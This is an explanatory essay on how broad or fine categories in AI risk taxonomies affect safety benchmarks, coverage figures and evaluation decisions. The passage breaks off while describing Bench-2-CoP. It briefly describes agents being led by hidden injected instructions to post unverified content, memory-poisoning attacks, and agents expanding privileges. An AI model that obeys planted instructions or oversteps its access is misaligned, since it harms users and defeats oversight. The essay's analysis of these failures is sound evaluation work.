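# Lumping and Splitting in AI Risk Taxonomies: How the Fineness of Categories Affects Safety Evaluation

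## What lumping and splitting mean in AI risk classification

Lumping means putting different cases into one broad category because their similarities seem to matter more than their differences, and splitting means dividing that category because the differences seem to matter more. People who classify the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) do both. One official European list has four broad risks, while a set of labels for screening chatbot traffic has 854 at its lowest level. The numbers differ partly because the people who made these lists worry about different things, and partly because they divide the same risks into broader or narrower categories.

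The sorting matters most in safety evaluation, the testing of an AI model for dangerous or unwanted behavior. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, uses the term "model evaluations" for a range of methods of assessing systemic risks (roughly, risks large enough to affect a whole society), and treats them as part of a model's entire life cycle. One simple kind of evaluation tests whether a language model refuses unsafe requests. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) puts 440 such requests to each model, ten for each of 44 topics, and classes every response as a refusal or a fulfillment. A response that apologizes first but then gives substantial help counts as a fulfillment. A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. Testers use categories twice in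 such a test, first to decide which test items to write and later to decide which results to average together.

Hazard, harm, risk and incident mean different things. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses the usual definition of risk from safety engineering, a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. On that definition, a system can be safe without being free of risk, as long as the risk is acceptable for the use in question. Suppose a chatbot will write convincing letters from an investment adviser who does not exist. That tendency is a hazard, a source of possible harm. The harm is the savings that readers of the letters lose. The risk is how likely such losses are and how bad they would be. An incident is a particular occasion, with a date and usually a victim, when such a loss happened or nearly happened. Everyday usage in the field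 is looser. Benchmark designers often use "hazard" for a type of dangerous response, and many "risk" taxonomies list hazards or harms without giving their likelihood.

### Where the words come from

The terms "lumper" and "splitter" come from nineteenth-century British botany. The Oxford English Dictionary credited them to Charles Darwin, but Glenn Branch's *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?*, published by the National Center for Science Education, cites earlier uses of each. A botanist wrote of the "lumper of species" in a monograph read in 1840, and complaints about "splitting hairs" over species date from at least 1834. The earliest writer Branch found using the two ideas together was the naturalist Edward Newman, who wrote in 1845 that the talents of "hair-splitting" and "lumping" were both giving way to truth.

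The quarrel was still going ten years later, when Hewett Watson wrote to Darwin on 13 August 1855. Watson estimated that Joseph Hooker, his example of a lumper, would recognize some 60,000 species of vascular plants, perhaps far fewer, while Alexis Jordan, the splitter, would divide the same plants into 300,000. He thought that a species in Hooker's sense might be closer to a genus in Jordan's, and complained that the word "species" made exact comparison impossible. One of his examples was the bramble, which Linnaeus treated as a single species, some later botanists as 50 to 100, and others as about half a dozen.

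Darwin found the disagreement between lumpers and splitters useful. In 1857 he was tabulating which species had recorded varieties, according to the size of their genus, to argue that varieties are species in the making. On 1 August he wrote to J. D. Hooker asking for more regional plant lists to tabulate, and remarked that "It is good to have hair-splitters & lumpers". Presumably a pattern that appeared in both groups' lists was less likely to result from one compiler's habits.

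Watson's complaint applies to AI with little change. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They note that people may use one word for different problems or different words for the same problem.

### Dividing a category, adding one, adding a facet

A taxonomy is a set of named categories into which people sort risks, incidents or test items. Many taxonomies have levels, with broad categories at the top and narrower ones inside them. A category that is not divided further is a leaf category. Granularity is how finely a taxonomy divides its subject at the level being used, so a single taxonomy can be coarse at its top level and very fine at its leaves.

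Refinement has a stricter meaning. One taxonomy refines another if it only divides the old categories, so that every new category lies inside exactly one old category. Evaluators can then add up results for the new categories to get results for the old ones, but to get new results from old ones they have to re-sort every test item.

A small scheme might have three categories (fraud, hate speech and self-harm) and 30 test items on fraud. Its makers could change it in at least three ways.

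The makers of the scheme could refine it by dividing fraud into investment fraud, identity fraud and romance fraud. If the division is complete, each of the 30 fraud items now belongs to one of the three narrower categories, and the scheme covers exactly what it covered before. If some items concern, say, fake charities, the makers also need an "other fraud" category to keep those items in the scheme.

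They could notice that the scheme had no category for cyberattacks and add one. This increases the number of categories, as dividing fraud did, but it extends the scheme to a new risk and leaves the 30 fraud items where they were.

Or they could add a facet, an independent dimension of classification. For example, they might record for every item whether a person is using the AI to deceive someone or the AI is deceiving a person on its own initiative. This distinction applies to each kind of fraud, so three kinds of fraud and two kinds of deceiver give six combinations. With a little rewording, it also applies to hate speech.

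All three changes occur in practice. Xie and colleagues refined the broad heading "Illegal Activities", found in several earlier datasets, by replacing it with narrower ones such as "Fraud" and "Animal-related Crimes". The law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* reports an addition to the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a new subdomain for multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI agents interact. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that the repository also has facets, with one taxonomy of domains and another, causal taxonomy of how, when and why each risk occurs.

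A long list of leaf categories can also conceal facets. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) presents 314 leaf categories drawn from government and company policies. Sixty of them come from pairing every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as caste, occupation and pregnancy status. Another 72 come from pairing privacy violations with types of sensitive data. So 132 of the 314 leaves, or 42%, come from combining two short lists. There is nothing wrong with this method, but it means the list contains far fewer than 314 separately identified dangers.

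A drop in the number of categories also doesn't necessarily mean that a taxonomy has become coarser. SORRY-Bench went from 45 categories to 44 when "Impersonation" was removed, which narrowed the benchmark's coverage without making its categories coarser. According to Xie, Qi and colleagues' *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025), they removed the category because its definition was ambiguous and most models mostly complied with such requests.

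### How many categories the schemes have

The schemes in the table below serve different purposes. The European code lists the four risks that providers must always assess, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AILuminate is a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Opir is a family of small models that screen what users type and what chatbots answer (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026).

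| Scheme | What people sort with it | Categories, from broadest to narrowest level | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models | 4 specified risks | CSET |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks taken from published frameworks | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
| AILuminate | Hazardous chatbot responses | 12 | MLCommons |
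| SORRY-Bench | Requests that a model might refuse | 4 domains, 44 categories (45 before March 2025) | Xie and colleagues |
| AIR 2024 | Risks named in government and company policies | 4, 16, 45, 314 | *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* |
| Opir | Prompts and responses to screen | 16, 126, 854 | Stepanov and Smechov |

The table only roughly orders the schemes from lumpers to splitters. Three of them have four top-level categories, but the categories differ widely. The European code has chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. AIR 2024 has system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. SORRY-Bench has hate speech, help with crimes or torts, inappropriate topics, and unqualified advice. The European code also has what amounts to a large residual category,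 because, according to CSET, providers must look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

Fineness also varies within a scheme. Opir has 177 leaf labels for biological, medical and environmental harm and 30 for violence and physical harm. Another 36 of its 854 leaves mark content as harmless or uncertain, so that the screening model can learn to let through a question about medicine, for example. Opir's top-level category for weapons of mass destruction has 67 leaves, whereas the European code has a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

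### The quarrel over "AI safety"

The best-known argument about lumping in this field is over the term "AI safety" itself. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2024) reported that the term had come to cover everything from human extinction to biased algorithms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for getting banks to use AI fairly in lending, because "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made a milder version of the point, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

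Albergotti took their side for reasons more institutional than logical, arguing that no single body has the capacity to handle every effect of AI. The US workplace safety agency protects workers from physical harm, and nobody asks it to retrain the unemployed or cut carbon emissions. Albergotti also argued that work on bioweapons may lose political support if it shares a label with disputes over diversity in generated images.

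Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed this history. Nelson argued that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams used the broad meaning first, and that the British government tried to narrow it in 2023 to technical problems of future systems. In response to the political worry, Nelson said the wider American agenda included causes with some support in both parties, such as the mental health of young people, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers.

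Who is right about the history depends on the starting point. Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, which is concerned with harm to human health, property and the environment. By that standard, injustice and extinction are both later additions, which weakens either camp's claim to the original meaning. They also find the concept expanding to include milder harms, such as lowered emotional wellbeing. And they quote the British institute counting biased outputs and systemic discrimination among "safety-relevant properties", so Nelson seems to overstate how narrow the British conception is.

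Some of the widening is deliberate. Fearnley and Habli cite the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which in 2023 urged the government to adopt an "expansive" definition ranging from accidents to suppliers' poor labor practices. Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the expansion is progress. It pushes developers to specify which harms they mean when they argue that a system is acceptably safe. But Fearnley and Habli also describe a field split into factions and at risk of overload, and warn that blurred boundaries make it easier to pass off gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety.

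Yudkowsky's premise seems hard to deny, but how much a name covers is a separate choice from how finely people divide what it covers. An organization can file unfair lending and engineered pandemics under "AI safety" and still give each its own tests, pass mark and staff. The objection applies when the shared name comes with a shared budget, a single team or one average score. Nelson's argument supports including the wider harms but does not require averaging them with the rest.

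The same check works on any category, including those lower in a taxonomy. An evaluator holds the model's responses fixed and asks which decisions change when the category is divided. If a model refuses 27 of the 30 fraud items, its refusal rate is 90%, which passes a developer's release requirement of 85%. The same responses can then be sorted into the three kinds of fraud, with ten items each. If the model refused nine of each kind, the developer's decision stays the same, and the division has not yet been useful. If it refused every request about investment and identity fraud but only seven of the ten about romance fraud, the developer may delay the release, retrain the model on romance fraud, or at least write more test items for it, since ten is a very small sample.

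## When a distinction deserves its own category

An evaluator needs test results to check whether splitting a category changes a decision. Taxonomy writers have to choose their categories earlier, often before anyone has written a test item. Philosophers, psychologists and information scientists have long studied how to make that choice, mostly for minerals, plants and software, and much of what they found also applies to AI risks.

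### Kinds in nature and kinds made for a purpose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that follows divisions in nature and does not depend on what people want or do. Chemical elements are the standard example. Chlorine has 17 protons and argon has 18, and no atom lies between them, so nobody has to decide where the line goes. "Culinary vegetables" and "cars manufactured in Germany" exist as categories because cooks and car buyers find these groupings useful, though they aren't arbitrary.

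Where there are natural kinds, lumpers and splitters can be wrong about the facts. The name "jade" covers two minerals, and a geologist who treats them as one has made a mistake, even if jewelers find the single word convenient.

AI risks are rarely like that. What counts as fraud or a privacy violation depends on laws and customs. Psychiatrists have a similar difficulty with mental disorders. In *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011) accept that members of some classes share an essence, as atoms of an element do, but reject this model for psychiatric disorders, which have many causes and unclear boundaries. One alternative they discuss is the practical kind, whose advocates put off the question of what is real and try to define useful classes.

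A practical purpose can be a reason to look for something, but it doesn't guarantee that the thing exists. Zachar (2002), in *The Practical Kinds Model as a Pragmatist Theory of Classification*, holds that people can value several ways of dividing the world without "whatever-goes relativism". An example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, supports Zachar. "Child abuse" became a category in 1961, in discussions among pediatricians in Denver, and its meaning shifted as legislators, police and social workers took it up, but there were real cases of abused children. "Satanic ritual abuse" was also a category that people made, but after an exhaustive investigation of reported cases in Britain in the 1990s, an independent commission concluded that the evidence supported none of the charges.

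People with different purposes may also need different categories. In *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds*, Ingo Brigandt argues that scientific kinds serve practical, political and ethical aims as well as the pursuit of knowledge, and that the aims behind a single kind can conflict. Regulators want categories that match legal duties, while engineers retraining a model want categories that match their training examples. There may be no list that suits both. Similarly, gardeners call the calla and the canna lilies, but botanists put neither in the genus *Lilium*.

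### Definitions, family resemblance and the basic level

On the oldest view of categories, each has a definition, a set of features that all its members have and nothing else has. "Triangle" has such a definition, but Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that many ordinary words do not. Board games, ball games and solitaire share no single feature that makes them games. They resemble each other in different ways, as relatives do when some share a nose and others a walk. Wittgenstein called this family resemblance.

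Many AI risk categories seem to be families of related cases with no single defining feature. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) presents a Korean safety benchmark for models that take images as well as text. Its "hate and unfairness" category covers extreme hostility toward individuals, groups or ideologies, and unjust treatment based on attributes such as age, nationality or economic status. A racial slur, a comment mocking striking delivery workers and a hiring rule that excludes older applicants could all fit, but it is hard to name a feature that all three share and a merely rude remark lacks.

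Splitting such a category doesn't necessarily make its boundaries clearer. If the benchmark divided hate and unfairness by target group, a rater would still have to decide whether the joke about delivery workers is hateful, and then which group it targets.

Psychologists have also studied which level of a hierarchy people find easiest to use. In experiments published in 1976, Eleanor Rosch and colleagues asked people to list the attributes of things named at different levels. People listed few for "furniture", many for "chair", and only slightly more for "kitchen chair". Rosch called the middle level, that of "chair", the basic level. By analogy, "fraud" may be at the basic level for most people, with "societal risks" above it and "romance fraud" below. This may partly explain why so many benchmarks use a dozen or so categories with familiar names. But the basic level depends on expertise,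 and a virologist may find "biological weapons" as vague as "furniture". The level people find easiest also need not be the level at which a model's failures differ.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) examines what happens to things that have no category. One of its studies is of the Nursing Interventions Classification, a catalog of what nurses do. Hospital records had left out much of this work, and the catalog's makers hoped that naming it would make it visible to administrators and researchers. Bowker and Star saw that this could also hurt nurses, because managers can monitor and ration work once they can count it. Both effects are likely in AI safety. A risk with its own row in a table of results gets attention from people who would otherwise not think of it, but developers may then try to improve the result in that row rather than reduce the risk.

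### Criteria for a useful taxonomy

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) tried to turn this kind of thinking into a procedure in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. They had surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in computing and business. They could not identify the method used in 30 of them, and judged that 24 relied on intuition.

They define a taxonomy as a set of *n* dimensions, *D*₁ to *D*ₙ, where each dimension *D*ᵢ has *k*ᵢ characteristics, with *k*ᵢ at least 2. Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension, so the characteristics in a dimension must be mutually exclusive (no object has two of them) and collectively exhaustive (every object has at least one). In their example, one dimension separates mobile applications that people use synchronously from those they use asynchronously, and another separates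 applications that only deliver information from those that also receive it. Mobile TV is synchronous and only delivers information. In these terms, an ordinary list of harms is a taxonomy with one dimension.

In this procedure, the designer first identifies the taxonomy's users and their purpose, then derives a "meta-characteristic" that serves as the basis for choosing all the other characteristics. For example, someone sorting computers by processing power needs different dimensions from someone sorting them by how people use them. The designer then works in rounds, either grouping real examples or proposing dimensions and looking for examples that fit, until the taxonomy meets the stopping conditions.

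A useful taxonomy, according to Nickerson and colleagues, has five properties:

- It is concise enough for people to understand and apply.
- It is robust, meaning that it has enough dimensions and characteristics to tell the objects apart.
- It is comprehensive, with a place for every known object in its domain.
- It is extendible, so that users can add to it when new kinds of object appear.
- It is explanatory, so that an object's place in it tells people something about the object.

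Lumpers and splitters disagree largely about how to balance conciseness against robustness. Nickerson and colleagues acknowledge that the two can conflict, but leave the right minimum and maximum to future research. They suggest a limit of seven dimensions, plus or minus two, but this limit doesn't cover the number of categories within each dimension. They sought useful taxonomies rather than correct ones, and the only sufficient condition for usefulness they could offer was that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is tautological.

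Later users have loosened the criteria. Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used the method to classify what helps or hinders organizations when they respond to cyberattacks. For flexibility and robustness, they departed from the requirements to be concise and comprehensive, and instead stopped when taxonomies that two people had completed separately agreed well enough. Their main difficulty was that the method suits discrete properties, such as storage size or processor speed, better than complex and ambiguous research findings. AI harms seem more like those findings than like discrete properties.

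One of the stopping conditions is also awkward for risks. It requires every characteristic to have at least one object, so if a characteristic has none, the designer must find one or delete the characteristic. If the objects are past incidents, a taxonomy of AI risks would have no place for an engineered pandemic planned with a chatbot's help, because none has happened. This problem doesn't arise if the objects are scenarios or test items.

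### Why a single list of harms overlaps

Kim and colleagues adapted part of their benchmark from MM-SafetyBench, a 13-category benchmark published in 2024, and they criticize its categories for overlapping. "Economic harm" and "fraud" both concern financial damage, and "physical harm" and "illegal activity" both include violent acts. A request for a letter that will sell worthless bonds to pensioners fits both "fraud," which describes what the user is doing, and "economic harm," which describes what happens to the pensioners. Two careful people may label the request differently, and the refusal rates of both categories will then depend partly on who did the labeling.

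Kim and colleagues re-sorted the material into 11 categories by how the harm comes about. They moved the fraud items to "illegal or unethical" and divided the economic harm items between that category and "sensitive uses", which covers specialized advice that could sway a user's decisions. They also moved the three former categories of legal, financial and health advice into sensitive uses. After reading all 144 physical harm items, they divided them among violence, self-harm and weaponization. The old benchmark had too little material on copyright and on anthropomorphism, meaning output that presents an AI as having emotions or consciousness, so they wrote 50 new queries for each.

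The new scheme has fewer categories than the old one, but it also splits some of the old categories, so neither scheme is a subdivision of the other. Weaponization now combines malware, once its own category, with some of the old physical harm items, so nobody can calculate a weaponization score from the 13 old scores without going back to the individual items.

Some categories still overlap, although Kim and colleagues write that their structure eliminates overlap. "Illegal or unethical" covers any content that promotes illegal behavior. Making a nerve agent, publishing a stranger's medical records and pirating a film are illegal in most countries, but they also belong under weaponization, privacy and copyrights, respectively. Raters need a further rule, such as choosing the more specific category.

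It is hard to make the categories in a single list of harms both mutually exclusive and exhaustive. A harmful event has a means, a victim and a consequence, and everyday names for harms refer to whichever is most striking. "Fraud" and "malware" refer to means, "child safety" to a victim, and "economic harm" to a consequence. Categories will overlap in a list that mixes these. A list based on only one of them, such as consequences, can have exclusive categories but will not separate a swindle from bad investment advice. Exhaustiveness is difficult because nobody has a complete inventory of harms to check the list against. Adding an "other" category makes the list exhaustive only in a formal sense.

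### A test for splits

If risk categories are practical kinds, a split is justified only when the parts differ in at least one of four respects: their cause, the test needed to find them, the results a model gets on them, or the response they call for. Any two requests differ in some way, so the difference has to be big enough to change what somebody does. Designers can usually judge cause, test and response in advance. Results come later, and may justify a split that nobody planned or give a reason to remove one that seemed obvious.

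Chemical and biological weapons qualify for separate categories even before anyone tests a model. They cause harm differently, since some biological agents multiply and spread from person to person and chemicals don't. Judging a model's answers takes a chemist for chemical weapons and a microbiologist for biological ones. The responses differ too, since governments control the sale of certain chemicals to prevent chemical attacks, and access to pathogens and synthetic DNA to prevent biological ones. Yet KSAFE-MM puts both in its weaponization category, together with firearms, cyberattacks and sabotage of infrastructure. A developer can see from a bad score in that category that something is wrong, but not which specialist to call. The European code also puts chemical and biological threats in one category, but this is easier to defend because the category states what providers must assess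 rather than giving them a single score.

Whether to split hate speech by target group is harder to decide. The cause is much the same whichever group a user wants to insult, and so is the usual response, a refusal under the same policy. The tests partly differ, because evaluators can swap one group's name for another's in a sentence but can't do this with slurs, coded terms or historical grievances, which take local knowledge. Results may well differ too, since a model can learn to refuse jokes about one nationality but still write them about another. This is a good reason to record the target group of every test item and compare the scores, but not yet to create 20 separate categories of hate speech, because the target group matters equally for harassment, biased hiring advice and incitement to violence. If one group's score turns out much worse, the developer should provide a remedy specific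 to that group, and a separate category is then justified.

Methods of self-harm mostly don't deserve separate categories, because the distress behind them and the right response are broadly similar. Whatever method a person mentions, the model should withhold instructions, take the person seriously and point to help. A published list of methods could also do harm. Other distinctions are more useful. KSAFE-MM's definition of self-harm covers both content that glorifies it and content that provides specific methods, and these are different failures that need different test items. A person who describes their own despair also needs a different answer from someone who wants to push a classmate toward self-harm. Tracking methods could still be useful if a model answered carefully about well-known methods and carelessly about obscure ones, but evaluators can keep those tags in their private records.

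Kim and colleagues' figures illustrate how much the third part of the test, measured results, depends on the items used. They tested 12 models on two sets of items, one adapted from MM-SafetyBench and one written around Korean issues, and counted an attack as successful if either of two AI judges found the response harmful. On the adapted items, attacks on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 succeeded 54.7% of the time for both violence and weaponization, so dividing physical harm into the two categories seems to have gained nothing for that model. On the Korean items, the rates were 44.5% for violence and 77.7% for weaponization, and all 12 models did worse on weaponization. The two sets also differ in their images and wording, so it isn't clear what caused the gap, but an evaluator who dropped the split after seeing only the adapted items would have missed it.

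Some designers rely on the fourth part alone. In *TSHA*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of household dangers for models that interpret pictures and video. They began with 12,487 distinct phrases for hazards and merged labels only when these described the same actionable hazard. "Wet floor", "water on the floor" and "slippery tile" became one type. Loose cords, an overloaded power strip and electricity near water stayed separate because a householder would have to deal with each differently. They ended up with 64 types in 12 parent groups.

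This is a good rule for a home inspector, who can see the hazard and needs to know what to fix, but it is less complete for a developer. One round of safety training may remedy many kinds of harmful request, and a rule based on the remedy alone would then merge risks that need different experts to test them. The rule doesn't settle every case in home inspection either. A cable across a walkway could go under electrical hazards or under slips, trips and falls. Yu and colleagues say they assign borderline cases by the main mechanism of injury or failure, but they file the cable under electrical hazards when the description focuses on the cable, even though the injury would be a fall. Electrical hazards are the largest parent group, with 3,801 occurrences against 3,729 for slips, trips and falls, so moving 37 cable occurrences from the first group to the second would reverse their order.

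### Facets as an alternative to splitting

When a distinction applies across many categories, as target groups do, a facet records it with fewer labels than a split in each category. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses three facets to describe failures by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The facets are the source of the risk (8 labels), the way the agent failed (14) and the resulting harm (10). These 32 labels can describe 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations, each of which would need its own entry in a single list.

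In one example from Li and colleagues, hidden instructions lead an agent to post a summary on the chat platform Discord without verifying it. In a single list, an evaluator would have to choose between "prompt injection" (planting instructions for the agent in material it reads), "unverified information" and "harm to public discussion". With facets, each label can describe a different aspect of the event. Li and colleagues say they chose this design because flat taxonomies often mix concepts from different levels, which produces overlapping labels.

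Facets reduce overlap between questions, but the categories within a facet can still overlap. An agent can fail in two ways at once, yet the benchmark's annotators must pick one primary label per facet. They label the source of risk by the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, the type of failure by the dominant unsafe behavior, and the harm by the principal consequence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss valid secondary interpretations, and their raters agreed less often on the type of failure than on the source or the harm.

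The larger problem is that most combinations stay empty. ATBench contains 1,000 records of agents at work, of which 497 are unsafe. Even if every unsafe record had a different combination of labels, 623 of the 1,120 combinations would have no example. Some of these gaps are harmless, since it is difficult to imagine an agent inflicting psychological harm by running up a needlessly large computing bill. Others would be worth testing, such as an agent that relies on a corrupted reading and injures someone. Someone has to go through the empty combinations to tell which ones matter, because the count alone doesn't show this.

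An evaluator can still report each facet separately. This is far more useful than reporting each combination, because the unsafe records average about 62 per source, 36 per type of failure and 50 per type of harm, but fewer than one per combination. Nickerson and colleagues' conditions allow empty combinations, since they require an example for every characteristic but not for every combination. In their study of mobile applications, they treat empty combinations as possible openings for new products. An ordinary split is simpler for a distinction that matters in only one place, such as chemical versus biological weapons.

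### Severity as a separate dimension

Severity is the clearest candidate for a facet, because almost any category of harm can include both trivial and disastrous cases. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, points out that a privacy harm can be a draft that the user can still discard or an irreversible disclosure to outsiders. If a category contains both, its failure rate does not show how bad the failures were.

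Owiredu-Ashley grades the actions of AI agents on a seven-level scale.

| Level | Worst thing the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing harmful |
| 1 | Attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| 2 | Completed a reversible action affecting only the current user |
| 3 | Completed an irreversible action affecting only the current user |
| 4 | Affected another party, an external address or shared data |
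| 5 | Expanded someone's privileges, for example by granting access |
| 6 | Completed a chain of harmful actions of increasing severity |

Evaluators can apply the scale without knowing the type of harm, so they can use it alongside any taxonomy. With 12 categories of harm and the scale's seven levels, they would have 19 labels to learn, instead of 84 combined categories such as "irreversible fraud".

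The levels are in order, but the distances between them have no meaning, so an average of 3.5 would be hard to interpret. The order also reflects a value judgment that any effect on another party is worse than any effect confined to the user, so an unwanted calendar invitation to a colleague ranks above the permanent deletion of the user's only copy of a thesis. And the levels don't account for quantity, so leaking one address and leaking a million both reach level 4. A practical advantage of keeping severity separate from the categories of harm is that an organization with other priorities could change the order or add a measure of scale without changing those categories.

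### The warning from biology

Biologists use the pejorative term "taxonomic inflation" for splitting that goes too far, when the number of recognized species rises because known organisms are reclassified rather than because new ones are found. Typically, someone promotes several subspecies to full species because of small differences, often genetic ones. Critics suspect that conservation is sometimes the motive, since it is easier to win protection for a rare species than for an isolated population of a common one.

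People who build AI taxonomies are similarly tempted to separate risks that don't differ in cause, test, result or response. A benchmark with 300 categories looks more thorough than one with 12, even if many of its categories, like many of AIR 2024's, come from pairing items from short lists. A risk may also attract researchers and money more easily if it has its own category than if it is a subheading in another.

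Splitters can reply that some late splits in biology were discoveries. In the early twentieth century, malaria was absent from parts of Europe where its supposed carrier, the mosquito *Anopheles maculipennis*, was common. Differences in the eggs helped entomologists work out that the name covered several species that look almost identical as adults. Some bite people and transmit malaria, while others feed mainly on livestock. Anyone who had examined only the adults would have thought the split needless, but it explained why some areas had the mosquitoes without the disease, and it allowed health officials to target the species that transmit malaria.

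Geneticists have found several distinct lineages of the stone moroko, a small fish, living side by side in waters it has invaded. Researchers see no practical advantage in naming them separately, because the distinction helps neither to study the invasion nor to control it. The genetic differences are real in both the moroko and the mosquito, but only the mosquito's changed what people should do. AI evaluators often won't know in advance whether a distinction will change what they should do. They can still split a category later if they record details such as the target, language and method with each test item, even while they report one score for the whole category.

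## What it means to say that a risk is covered

Once evaluators have a taxonomy, they can count how many of its categories they have tested. Developers, regulators and critics all like such figures, but a statement like "these tests cover 90% of the risks" can mean several things, and redrawing the categories can change the percentage even if the tests stay the same.

### Nominal, effective and weighted coverage

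Suppose a taxonomy has *K* categories, and a set of tests has *n*ᵢ items in category *i*. Nominal coverage is the share of categories that have at least one item:

nominal coverage = (1/*K*) × Σᵢ [*n*ᵢ ≥ 1]

The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum is the number of tested categories. A category with one badly worded question adds as much to the sum as a category with a thousand good ones.

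Effective coverage is stricter. It is the share of categories with enough valid items to support a stated conclusion about each. If *v*ᵢ is the number of valid items in a category and *m*ᵢ is the number that the conclusion requires, then:

effective coverage = (1/*K*) × Σᵢ [*v*ᵢ ≥ *m*ᵢ]

The number of attempts evaluators need depends on what they want to conclude. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent once, they know that it can, but they need many attempts to conclude that it almost never does. Validity is harder to express as a number. The European Commission's Code of Practice calls for two kinds. A test has internal validity if its results are accurate in the test setting, which requires, for example, large enough samples and questions that the model did not see in training. It has external validity if its results are a fair guide to the model's behavior elsewhere.

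Both formulas treat a nuisance and a catastrophe alike. To correct for this, evaluators can give each category a weight *w*ᵢ based on likelihood, severity or both, the two components of risk used in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety benchmarks:

weighted coverage = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ [*v*ᵢ ≥ *m*ᵢ] / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests a week for spam, 100 for help with fraud and one for help with a biological weapon. Its developer has good tests only for spam and fraud, so effective coverage is two categories out of three, or 67%. Weighted by exposure (here, the number of requests), coverage is 1,100/1,101, or 99.9%. If the developer also judges a fraud request to be 50 times as harmful as a spam request, and a bioweapon request 100,000 times as harmful, coverage drops to 6,000/106,000, or 5.7%.

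Nobody knows these ratios, and the result is sensitive to them. If a bioweapon request is only 10,000 times as harmful as a spam request, coverage is 37.5%. But a developer who counts the categories equally is also making a judgment about severity, by treating spam as if it were as harmful as biological weapons. No choice of weights can account for a risk that the taxonomy leaves out.

### The same tests at 50%, 90% and 10%

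Suppose a taxonomy has two categories, fraud and cyberattacks. A developer has 90 test items on fraud and none on cyberattacks, so nominal coverage is 50%. Then someone divides fraud into nine kinds without adding or removing any tests. If the 90 items include ten of each kind, nine of the ten categories now have tests, and coverage is 90%. If all 90 items concern investment fraud, only one of the ten categories has tests, and coverage is 10%.

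In general, if fraud has *m* parts and the developer has tests for *j* of them, coverage is *j*/(*m* + 1). With enough parts, this can be arbitrarily close to 100% or to zero. Merging the two original categories into "crime" would make it 100%. A coverage percentage is therefore meaningless unless its author states which level of the taxonomy it refers to.

The rise to 90% is more misleading than the fall to 10%. Coverage rises because cyberattacks, still completely untested, have shrunk from half of the list to a tenth of it. The fall partly reflects a real limitation, since the fraud tests were much narrower than their label. Evaluators can separate the two effects by fixing weights before they split any category. If fraud and cyberattacks each have half of the total weight, and the nine kinds of fraud share their half equally, coverage stays at 50% when the developer has tests for all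 nine kinds and falls to 5.6% when it has tests for only one.

The same difficulty arises in surveys of real tests. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) sorted 40 benchmarks into ten categories of risk. Nine categories have at least one benchmark devoted mainly to them, so nominal coverage is 90%. The tenth, robustness, has none, but seven benchmarks test it in part, and counting those raises coverage to 100%.

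Li, Fung and colleagues' memory category seems well covered, with seven benchmarks. Most of these involve an attacker who plants false or malicious material in what the agent stores or retrieves. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction, such as "confirm before acting", when it summarizes a long history to save space. This can happen without an attacker, and they cite real incidents of it. If they had split memory into attacks and accidental loss, the second category would have had an obvious gap.

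### How 194,955 questions map onto four risks

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure coverage against the European Code. The AIR-Bench paper had already mapped older benchmarks to a much finer taxonomy, but *Bench-2-CoP* examines how well the tests that developers commonly report match a regulator's list. The Code specifies four risks, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as a "mandatory floor". It also lists possible sources of systemic risk, including capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do).

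Prandi and colleagues reviewed the documents of five developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They selected five benchmarks that these companies used and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by experts. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, is the largest, with 115,700. BBQ, a test of social bias, has 58,492. The others are CommonsenseQA (10,962), BIG-Bench Hard (6,511) and TruthfulQA (790), which is designed to draw out common misconceptions. Together, the six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

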